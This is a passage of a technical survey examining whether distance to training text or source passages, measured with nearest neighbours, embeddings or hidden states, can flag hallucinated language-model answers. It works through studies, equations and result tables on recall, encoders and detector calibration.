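| Score | Calibration error | AUROC | Excess error |
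|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.42 | 0.9835 | 10.60 |
| Distance only | 1.33 | 0.9865 | 9.36 |
| Distance and agreement | 0.95 | 0.9864 | 7.97 |

Agreement made the confidence figures more accurate, but its effect on ranking was mixed, since excess error fell but AUROC didn't improve. These tasks are also much easier to fit into the scheme than free text, because a film review has only two possible labels, one of them wrong, while the next token in a sentence has tens of thousands of possible values, several of which may be equally good.

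In theoretical work, Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A Note on k-NN Gating in RAG*, use agreement to define a score for the risk of hallucination, which they call discordance:

$$H(x) = w(x)\,\bigl(1 - p_{\text{LM}}(y_r \mid x)\bigr), \qquad w(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-d_i}$$

Here $y_r$ is the most common label among the $k$ neighbours, and $w$ is close to 1 when they are all very near. Discordance is high when nearby examples support one label but the model gives that label a low probability. In the Saudi example, $w$ is 0.333 and the model gave "Riyadh" a probability of 0.4, so discordance is 0.333 × 0.6, or 0.2. If all four distances were larger by 5, discordance would drop to about 0.001.

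So discordance is close to zero when there is no similar training text, which is when the neighbourhood check would reject the output. A text filter could reasonably use both, because the neighbourhood check detects a lack of evidence and discordance measures evidence for a different answer.

Biau and Boyer treat the language model as a classifier with a fixed list of labels, and their main illustration uses artificial points on a plane with three labels. They prove that the most common label among the neighbours becomes the most probable one as the memory grows, assuming that the memory and the questions come from the same source. In a corpus of web text, the most probable continuation is the one people write most often, which may be a common mistake.

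Neighbour-based token probabilities can also help detect whether a machine wrote a finished text. *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them this way and reached an average AUROC of 0.99 across eight commercial language models. Its datastore represents the style of a particular model, so a high score is not evidence that a text is true. Nobody appears to have tested neighbour agreement as a hallucination score for freely written answers.

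### From tokens to sentences

A filter that scores every token still needs a rule for accepting or rejecting the whole sentence. Averaging the scores can hide a short error. Suppose "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah." has eight tokens including the full stop, and every token except "Jeddah" scores 0.9. The sentence then averages 0.81, compared with 0.88 with "Riyadh" in its place. In a 40-token sentence whose other tokens also score 0.9, the averages would differ only slightly, at 0.88 and 0.90.

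Taking the lowest score solves that problem, because it gives 0.17 for "Jeddah" and 0.73 for "Riyadh" however long the sentence is. But a low score often means only that the sentence could have continued in many ways. In another of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, an article about a mushroom contains the words "In age, it develops". The neighbours gave "develops" a probability of only 0.031, and "generally" and "has" were almost as likely. A filter that used the minimum would reject this harmless sentence before the one about Jeddah. Longer answers also contain more such positions, so their minimum tends to be lower even if everything in them is true.

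Researchers who score answers with the model's own token probabilities have faced the same problem. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) proposes a compromise between scoring single tokens and whole answers by finding the short run of words with the lowest confidence, so that one unusual token has less influence. *The First Token Knows* (2026) scores an answer by its first content token alone, skipping punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". The score measures how concentrated the probability is on a few of the 100 most likely tokens at that position.

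*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an example of why the first token might matter most. The prompt is a request for an explanation about Obama, and the answer is "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The model's confidence is near zero for "Harry Potter" but rises almost to the maximum from "Philosopher's" onwards, because the start of the title makes the rest predictable. Average confidence therefore increases with the length of the wrong name. Neighbour agreement would probably behave the same way, since most training passages that contain "Harry Potter and the" continue with a real title.

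A long answer has many such starting points, one for each name, date or number. Scoring only those tokens seems more sensible than taking the mean or minimum over all tokens, but it requires another program to find them. Wong and colleagues instead limit the influence of very low token scores, treating them as outliers. That makes sense for judging who wrote a text, but in a hallucination filter a very low score may mark the error that the filter is meant to catch.

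### What later tests found

The fall in perplexity did not lead to better writing. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-2, a small model, with and without a datastore. The model was given the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote the next 150. Three professional editors and teachers preferred the text written without the datastore 51% of the time. The study also compared the names in the generated text with those in the real article, as a rough measure of invented facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.14 without the datastore and 0.13 with it.

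This is partly because the datastore raised the probability of the correct next token at only 42% of positions and lowered it at the rest. Overall perplexity improved because the gains were large. Low agreement with the neighbours is therefore common even when the text is right, so a filter that replaced the model's own confidence with agreement at every token would be risky.

The neighbours also became less useful as the generated text got longer. Their next tokens grew more varied faster than the model's own predictions grew uncertain. Wang and colleagues suspect that model-written text gradually drifts away from the human-written text in the datastore. A hallucination filter would always search with model-written text, so a limit chosen for the first sentence of an answer might be too strict for the tenth.

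These results don't rule out a filter, which needs useful neighbours only at the few positions where the answer states a fact. A system that uses neighbours to write needs them to be useful at almost every position, because otherwise small losses add up.

But neighbours can be wrong at those positions too. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added datastores to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The datastores helped with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, although on two sets of questions answerable from Wikipedia, a datastore that included Wikipedia text changed the scores by less than one point, mostly downwards.

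One of the questions was which supermarket chain is the largest in the UK. The model alone correctly answered "Tesco". With the datastore it answered "Asda", because one of the nearest passages contained the phrase "Supermarket giant" followed by "Asda". The passage was close in wording and subject, but it didn't show which chain was the largest. A filter based on agreement would have favoured the wrong answer.

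The filter would also have difficulty with answers that require reasoning. When a question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asked for the total, the model on its own correctly answered 11. The retrieved passages were about routes and passwords, and the number that followed was usually 10. The right answer to a new sum need not appear after any similar passage, so low agreement doesn't indicate a mistake in these cases. The filter would have to leave such answers alone or check them in another way.

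Geng and colleagues also tested a search that always succeeded, by making sure the correct answer was among the neighbours. The score on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 55.8 to 95.6. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it rose only from 23.6 to 46.4, so the correct answer was often present but outweighed. Their largest datastore held 610 million tokens, far fewer than a modern training corpus. A bigger one would contain more of the right passages but also more passages like the one about Asda.

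## Does being close to training text mean that an answer is true?

Being close to the training text doesn't make an answer true, and a true answer can be far from the training text. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Case | Example | What the check does |
|---|---|---|
| Near and true | "Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879." | Accepts it, rightly |
| Near and false | "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June." | Accepts it, wrongly |
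| Far and true | "Dante was born in the same city as Florence Nightingale." | Rejects it, wrongly |
| Far and false | "Dante was born in the same city as Marie Curie." | Rejects it, rightly |

An answer can be close to training text and still be false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. All three wrong answers probably have close neighbours, because any large corpus contains many sentences about people's birthdays. A true statement can also lack close neighbours, as few documents are likely to mention that Dante and Florence Nightingale were both born in Florence. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, but the false claim that she and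 Dante were born in the same city is about as unusual as the true one about Nightingale, so a nearest-neighbour check would probably not tell them apart.

The value of a filter depends on how many answers fall into each group. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are near and true, 15 near and false, 15 far and true, and 10 far and false. Without a filter, accuracy is 75%. The check accepts the 75 near answers, of which 60 are true, so accuracy among accepted answers is 80%. It rejects 10 of the 25 false answers, along with 15 true ones.

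### Well-documented facts

The best argument for the check is that language models answer more accurately about things that their training text mentions often. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

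Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people given the background text did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions that had few, because the model had rarely answered those correctly anyway. So the model does seem to learn the answers from the relevant documents.

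Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, repeated the test with OLMo-7B, whose training corpus is public, using 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93. However, this correlation is for groups of facts with similar frequencies, so it doesn't show how well frequency predicts whether a single answer is right, which is what a filter would need.

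Liu and colleagues also looked for the frequency cutoff that best predicted whether the model would recall a fact. For English it was 108 documents, and the prediction was right for 82% of facts. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. The prediction was wrong for about 215 facts, and only seven of these were rare facts that the model recalled. The other 200 or so were common facts that the model got wrong, and they made up most of the model's errors. A higher cutoff would have caught more of these errors but also rejected more right answers.

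Newer models show the same overall pattern, although researchers usually can't see the training data and have to estimate how often something appears in it. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports that models invent author names for academic papers less often when the papers are highly cited. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) pools results from 16 models and relates factual recall to model size and to the number of published works on a topic.

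Some evidence also favours using embeddings instead of literal strings. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy depends both on how often the training text mentions a thing and on how often it uses the particular name in the question. For the model Pythia-12B, accuracy correlated more strongly with mentions of the thing than with uses of the name. A search that recognises different names for the same thing should therefore be a better guide to accuracy than one that doesn't.

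However, all these studies count mentions of a specific fact or topic, which isn't the same as finding similar text. Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents that mention only the subject of the question or only the answer. These simpler counts correlated with accuracy overall, but not where fewer than five documents mentioned both. If a model is asked where Dante was born, a search for similar text might return a thousand passages about his poetry, none of which would have taught the model the answer.

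Even a document that mentions both the subject of a question and its answer may not show that the answer is correct. Kandpal and colleagues read one such document for each of 300 trivia questions, and only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues proved a more exact connection between training data and errors on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess. The result applies to base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

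The proof requires an estimate of how often a model will face facts that were missing from its training text. It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday the corpus doesn't contain. The model may remember the 200 birthdays that appear once perfectly well, since they are counted only to estimate how often missing birthdays would come up.

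Pretraining pushes a model to match the probabilities in its training text. If that text normally gives a date rather than "I don't know", the model will give a date even for someone who does not appear in the text. Only one of 365 dates is right, so its answer for such a person will almost always be wrong. The model's error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

Kalai and colleagues make this rigorous by turning the model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. The classifier accepts a birthday if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. They test it on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and prove that the model's own error rate is at least about twice the classifier's. For birthdays missing from the corpus, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss. It is wrong half the time, and doubling that gives an error rate close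 to 100%. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question $c$ (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. The corrections matter when $N$ is small. If sr is 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate before subtracting δ is 7.7% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

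The bound can't be improved much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm with an error rate of about sr. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it didn't cover questions or the answer "I don't know". In simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. In some cases they halved the rate by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which increased δ. Later training can have a similar effect by teaching a model to decline. A model that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors of this kind.

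This result is encouraging for the idea of checking answers against the training data. The errors it describes concern facts that the corpus doesn't contain, so a search for the fact itself would find nothing, and the filter could reject the answer without needing the right date.

But the result counts against a check based on similar subject matter. "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June" has the same form and subject matter as many true sentences. The limit L would have to admit only sentences with the same name and date to keep other people's birthdays from counting as neighbours. The check would then be a search for the statement itself, and it would work only if the encoder placed true paraphrases of the statement closer than false variants.

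### Errors with plenty of support

Sometimes the training text contains the false statement. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause of error, because large corpora contain many mistakes that models can repeat. If enough web pages claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, an answer that repeats the claim will have close neighbours in the training text, even with a better encoder or a larger index.

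One might hope that models learn to discount false text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, a modest preference for the truth, though smaller models showed none. When the mistakes all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size. (It fell below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.)

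These models are tiny by current standards, and they resisted one false rule of a different design. But a popular misconception is more like a consistent rule than random noise. If a model had learned a misconception from its training text, the check would compare its answer with the same misleading text.

Accurate training text can also lead to false answers that are close to it. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes how a popular fact can crowd out a related but less popular one. The hallucination rate rose linearly with the logarithm of how much more popular the dominant fact was. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of a similar effect, in which a frequent association leads a model to the wrong person or thing even when the prompt points to the right one. Naming Jeddah as the Saudi capital may be an error of this kind, and the neighbourhood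 check would count the large amount of text about Jeddah in the answer's favour.

### What embeddings register

A check could still catch invented details if embeddings reliably distinguished them from real ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) provides a large test of this as part of NameRank, a measure of how widely language models recognise a person or thing. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 people, software tools and other named things. Another model judged whether each answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that wasn't in the question. Li and Shi also measured the cosine similarity between each answer and a reliable reference description.

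Excluding those in which the model declined, 84,518 answers showed real recognition and 43,831 did not. The mean similarity was 0.88 (a cosine distance of 0.12) for the first group and 0.80 (a distance of 0.20) for the second. The two groups overlapped so heavily that no cutoff could separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist is close to the real one if it describes the right field, which the question had already named.

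This test was easier than the proposed check in one way, because it compared each answer with a correct description of the right person. A search through a whole corpus would also find descriptions of other people in the same field, and an invented biography might match one of those better than the correct one. But the test was also harder in that the answers were up to about 150 words long, and an embedding of a single sentence might be more sensitive to a wrong detail.

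However, the evidence on single sentences isn't reassuring. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a working safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine distance exceeds 0.4. The check missed all 56 of the meaning-altering changes that Frias tried. In an instruction for patients who report chest tightness, changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" produced a distance of 0.04.

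No distance limit, however strict, performed much better than guessing. The harmful changes produced distances of up to 0.17, while 15 faithful rewrites produced distances of up to 0.13. The check did worst on changed quantities and on instructions where "must" had become "should".

A false answer can be closer to a training sentence than a true one is, partly because people can usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one word, whereas restating it means replacing most of the words. Frias compared the two kinds of change 180 times, using nine encoder configurations, and the reversal always moved the embedding less than the faithful restatement did. When a false answer copies a training sentence's wording and is closer to it than a true answer in different words, a hallucination filter with a single distance limit cannot accept the true answer without also accepting the false one.

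Encoders can partly detect such changes. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best encoders distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, though the test used only ten sentence pairs per condition.

One problem is that the usual notion of similarity depends mainly on topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which count as similar under this notion even though they contradict each other. Different training can change this. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains an encoder to place "I will go to school" closer to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school".

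Encoders may have more trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, in this case 20% and 5%. On average, the encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Encoders built on large language models scored 56%, compared with 51% for the older type. One of them reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8, but the average for four-digit whole numbers was exactly 50%.

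This task requires judging which number is larger, while a neighbourhood check would only need to detect that two numbers differ. Deng and colleagues' results are therefore indirect evidence about whether such a check would catch wrong dates and amounts, but they suggest that numbers have little influence on a sentence's position in the embedding space.

Swapping names causes a similar problem, because the sentence keeps all its words. "Oracle sued Google" is true of a dispute over the Android operating system, and "Google sued Oracle" reverses the roles. Frias cites PAWS, a 2019 collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Models failed on these pairs until they had trained on similar ones.

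### True answers that no document contains

Even with a perfect encoder, a true answer could be far from any training text, because a model can work out answers it has never read. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which training documents contribute to such answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each document raised the probability of a given output, without retraining the model. They studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 5 million training documents.

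For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. The percentages show how often they found it.

| Type of question | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning, such as (7 − 4) × 7 | 7.4% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, the influential documents tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, they included a JavaScript function and a textbook exercise with the general formula. For the larger model, all 20 slope questions had such documents among their 100 most influential. The sample also included documents with some of the answers to the arithmetic questions, or steps towards them, but these had little influence.

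Ruis and colleagues could examine only part of the training data, and they acknowledge that they might have missed rare but important documents. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

Influence is also different from embedding distance. A worked example with other numbers may well lie close to a new, correct calculation, but it lies about as close to the same calculation with a wrong result, so the check would accept both. A distance limit strict enough to require the same numbers would reject both. Either way, the distance doesn't indicate whether the result is right.

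Other true answers are missing from the training text because nobody knew them when it was written. In July 2026, a mathematician working with Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed. Earlier documents could at most describe the question as open.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, mention this result and argue that discoveries and hallucinations, which are both statements that the training data doesn't contain, have a common source. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. As this share rose, the models identified more materials that had entered a public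 database after the training data was collected. In a separate test on unseen materials from the original database, the models also proposed more new formulas, both right and wrong.

Their theory also gives the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among new statements that are plausible, but not certain, given the training data. If γ is the average probability that such a statement from the model is true, the ratio is γ/(1 − γ). When γ is one quarter, the model is expected to produce one discovery for every three hallucinations. Distance might help to separate plausible statements from implausible ones, if the plausible ones lie closer to existing text. But a filter strict enough to reject all the plausible new statements would, in this example, lose one discovery for every three hallucinations it removed from that group.

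## How well do distance scores detect hallucinations in tests?

Distance scores catch some hallucinations, but how many depends mostly on which vectors they compare. Distances between sentence embeddings catch answers that have little to do with the subject, but miss most plausible errors. Distances between a language model's hidden states work better, and on some tasks they detect hallucinations more accurately than the model's token probabilities.

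Most of these tests compare outputs with a source passage, a small bank of labelled examples, or a collection of typical or correct outputs, and none of them searches a whole training corpus.

### Distance to a source passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using passages that software has found in a document collection. A detector can measure how far the answer is from those passages. This should be easier than the neighbourhood check, because there are only a few passages and they are usually about the right subject.

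*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested several such scores. The simplest is the cosine distance from the answer to the nearest passage. For the main results, Sinha averaged this distance with two other scores. One comes from a model that judges whether a passage implies a sentence, and the other is the share of the answer's words that have no similar word in the passages.

Sinha set the limit by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to guarantee an error rate. The procedure starts with a set of known hallucinations, computes the score of each, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. Suppose there are 99 of them. A new hallucination from the same source is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions: below all the others, between two neighbours, or above them all. If the limit is the fifth-lowest score, only five of these positions are below it, so the detector has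 a 95% chance of catching the new hallucination. In general, for $n$ known hallucinations and a permitted miss rate α, the limit is

$$\hat{\tau} = s_{(\lceil (n+1)\alpha \rceil)}$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$th-lowest score. The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of scores looks like, but only if new hallucinations resemble the old ones. It also puts no limit on false alarms, which are faithful answers that the detector flags. A detector that flagged everything would satisfy it.

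Calibrating on correct answers gives the opposite guarantee, limiting false alarms but not misses. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) compares a new prompt's score with those of prompts that the model answered correctly. If only two of 99 such prompts score at least as high, the new prompt gets a value of (1 + 2)/(1 + 99), or 0.03, and the detector flags it if that value is low enough.

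Sinha aimed to catch 95% of hallucinations on four datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries by GPT-4, Llama 2 and others | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | Subtle errors by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

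The WikiBio figure is rough because 92% of the 238 biographies contained hallucinations, leaving only about 19 that could cause a false alarm. The first and last rows differ much more clearly. Swapped answers averaged 0.49 and faithful ones 0.11, with no overlap in scores. On HaluEval, hallucinated answers averaged 0.33 and faithful ones 0.30. Catching 95% of the hallucinations there meant lowering the limit to 0.06, which would also flag every faithful answer.

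Aiming to catch only 80% of HaluEval's hallucinations hardly helped, because Sinha's false-alarm rate was still 90%. Flagging 80% of all answers at random would have caught as many hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of only 80%. About a fifth of the hallucinations fell below the distance limit for flagging, but only a tenth of the faithful answers did. Trusting the answers closest to their sources would therefore have raised the share of hallucinations among the accepted answers.

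A stronger encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers per text, also had a false-alarm rate of 100%. A pair of models that judge whether one text implies another did better, catching 93% of the hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 57%.

Sinha then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, the document and the response and asked it to answer "faithful" or "hallucination". It caught only 67% of the hallucinations, but it raised false alarms on only 7% of the faithful answers. With its limit set to also catch 67% of the hallucinations, the distance score raised false alarms on about 78% of the faithful answers, so 78% rather than 100% is the fair figure to compare with GPT-4o-mini's 7%. Checking 200 answers with GPT-4o-mini cost about two cents.

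Sinha also argues that distance scores will get worse as language models improve, because better models make more plausible mistakes. In a sample of 30 errors from each dataset, 73% of GPT-3's were invented biographical facts, while 87% of ChatGPT's were subtle rewordings or faulty inferences. The argument is plausible, but the two datasets differ in task as well as model. On RAGTruth, the false-alarm rate was about the same for OpenAI's models, Llama 2 and Mistral, at 86% to 89%.

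### A small bank of labelled examples

A bank of labelled examples shows whether the neighbours are good or bad, which the neighbourhood check can't do alone. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses such a bank to screen prompts for unsafe, off-topic or adversarial content. The bank holds just 50 examples to allow and 50 to reject, and the method requires no new model training.

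kNNGuard first adds an instruction that tells the language model to classify the input. It then takes the hidden state at the last token, from nine layers spread through the model. At each layer it finds the 13 nearest examples in the bank by cosine distance, and they vote:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i / d_i}{\sum_i 1 / d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the bank's label is "reject" and 0 if it is "allow". If the three neighbours are two "reject" examples at distances 0.2 and 0.4 and one "allow" example at 0.4, their weights are 5, 2.5 and 2.5, so the score is 7.5/10, or 0.75. The overall score is an average across the layers, with more weight on layers that separate the two groups more clearly. A second branch runs the same vote on sentence embeddings from a separate encoder, and kNNGuard normally uses whichever branch is more confident.

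*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) later tested whether this also works for hallucinations. It used HaluBench, where each item has a passage, a question, an answer and a label for whether the passage supports the answer. The table gives AUROC with a bank of short examples, averaged over two language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B.

| Input length | Hidden states | Sentence embeddings |
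|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 257 to 1,000 tokens | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| More than 1,000 tokens | 0.56 | 0.48 |

For the longest inputs, the hidden-state figures were 0.60 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma.

Detection using the embeddings was close to chance at every input length, partly because the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens and so never read the question and answer in the long inputs. But it did no better on the short inputs, which it read in full. An encoder that accepts 32,768 tokens scored 0.48 on the longest inputs.

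The same embeddings worked well for detecting harmful content, with an AUROC of up to 0.89 on long prompts. Harmfulness depends largely on topic, and Ronchetti found that the first, middle and last parts of a harmful prompt each indicated that it was harmful. Topic doesn't determine whether a passage supports an answer, because right and wrong answers to the same question usually share a topic.

Ronchetti also tried splitting long inputs into windows. For the embeddings, each window was 256 tokens long and overlapped the next by 64. On HaluBench, Ronchetti attached the question and answer to each window of the passage. The detector scored each window separately and averaged the two most suspicious scores. Even with windows, the embeddings' AUROC was close to chance (0.5), at 0.47 on the longest inputs and 0.55 on medium ones.

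To apply windows to the hidden states, Ronchetti took the vector at every 256th token. This lowered AUROC on the longest HaluBench inputs to 0.56, from 0.61 with a bank of longer examples. The answer comes at the end of each input, so the model computed most of these vectors before processing the answer. The same technique raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.83 on harmful content, where a single window can be enough to identify the text as harmful.

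The 0.99 on short inputs is the best result in any of these tests, but it may be partly due to how Ronchetti built the bank. HaluBench combines six datasets, and all the short examples in the bank came from one of them, HaluEval. Ronchetti removed test items that shared a passage or question with the bank, but other HaluEval items could remain in the test set. If HaluEval's false answers differ from its true ones in style, such as length or phrasing, the distance scores could reflect that difference rather than whether the passage supports the answer.

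The results for medium inputs are consistent with this worry. A bank of longer examples from two other datasets lowered AUROC from 0.71 to 0.65, even though its lengths should have suited these inputs better. A bank with examples from both sources raised it to 0.85. Ronchetti attributes the difference to length alone, but the mixture of datasets would also explain it. The audit doesn't test a bank from one dataset on short items from another, which would help settle the question.

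Input length affects distance. The average distance to the 13 nearest bank examples was about 0.69 for short HaluBench inputs and 0.86 for long ones, so a check with one fixed limit would reject many long inputs just for being long.

### Distance from typical outputs

A detector can also summarise its stored examples instead of searching them. Mahalanobis distance, which came up earlier as a score for images, needs only their average and their spread:

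$$\text{MD}(h) = (h - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

Here $h$ is the new vector, μ is the average of the stored vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose each vector has two unrelated numbers, with variances of 4 and 1. A point 2 units from the average scores 4/4, or 1, in the first direction and 4/1, or 4, in the second, where a departure of that size is more unusual.

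The summary is the same size however many examples go into it, but it assumes that the examples form a single cluster. According to *Rainproof* (2022), the hidden states of text-generating models form several clusters. The average can then fall in an empty region between them, where a very odd output would look typical. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't have this problem.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) applies the score to a model that summarises BBC news articles. The researchers averaged the hidden states of each summary into one vector and measured its distance to the vectors of 10,000 reference summaries. They then subtracted its distance to a background set of summaries that the model had written for general web pages.

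This distance score was very good at recognising unfamiliar material. It separated BBC articles from CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.958, and from Reddit stories with an AUROC of 0.998. The corresponding AUROCs for perplexity, which is low when the model gives its own tokens high probabilities, were 0.424 and 0.909. The model sometimes failed badly on unfamiliar articles, for example by summarising a CNN story as "All images are copyrighted".

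To test how well the scores recognised bad summaries, Ren and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate summaries from 1 to 5. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | BBC articles only | Four sources mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.235 | 0.422 |

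The combined figures come from a regression that also used the distance of the input article. Among the BBC articles, distance had almost no relation to quality. Distance became useful when the test included sources on which the model generally did worse. For a chatbot whose training corpus covers nearly every common subject, most questions are more like the BBC case.

In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in newer models. When they averaged an answer's hidden states into one vector, its Mahalanobis distance was about as good as random selection on nearly every dataset. They got better results by measuring each token's distance separately and then averaging. Hidden states from the middle layers usually worked best.

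The choice of reference examples also mattered. Vazhentsev and colleagues used tokens from the model's own answers to training questions. They avoided the pretraining text because it is huge and usually secret, and because a model may perform poorly on parts of it. On two datasets, keeping only the good answers raised their measure of filter quality by 0.2 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is a perfect filter.

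Their final method combines the distances from all layers using a regression trained on labelled answers. They compared it with two standard scores that need no stored examples. Sequence probability is the probability that the model gave its whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. Semantic entropy requires asking the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. As Li and colleagues define it, the score is

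$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $i$. If the model always answers "Riyadh", in whatever words, semantic entropy is 0. If it answers "Riyadh" 70% of the time and "Jeddah" 30%, the result is 0.61. High entropy means that the model keeps changing its mind, but a model that repeats the same mistake every time also scores 0.

The table gives filter quality for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. "Distance" is the version of the trained regression that subtracts a background distance.

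| Dataset | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Distance | Distance and sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.669 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.171 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 0.380 | 0.424 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.220 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

Distance clearly beat both standard scores on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On trivia, which is closest to what a hallucination filter would have to check, distance was much worse than sequence probability and added very little when combined with it.

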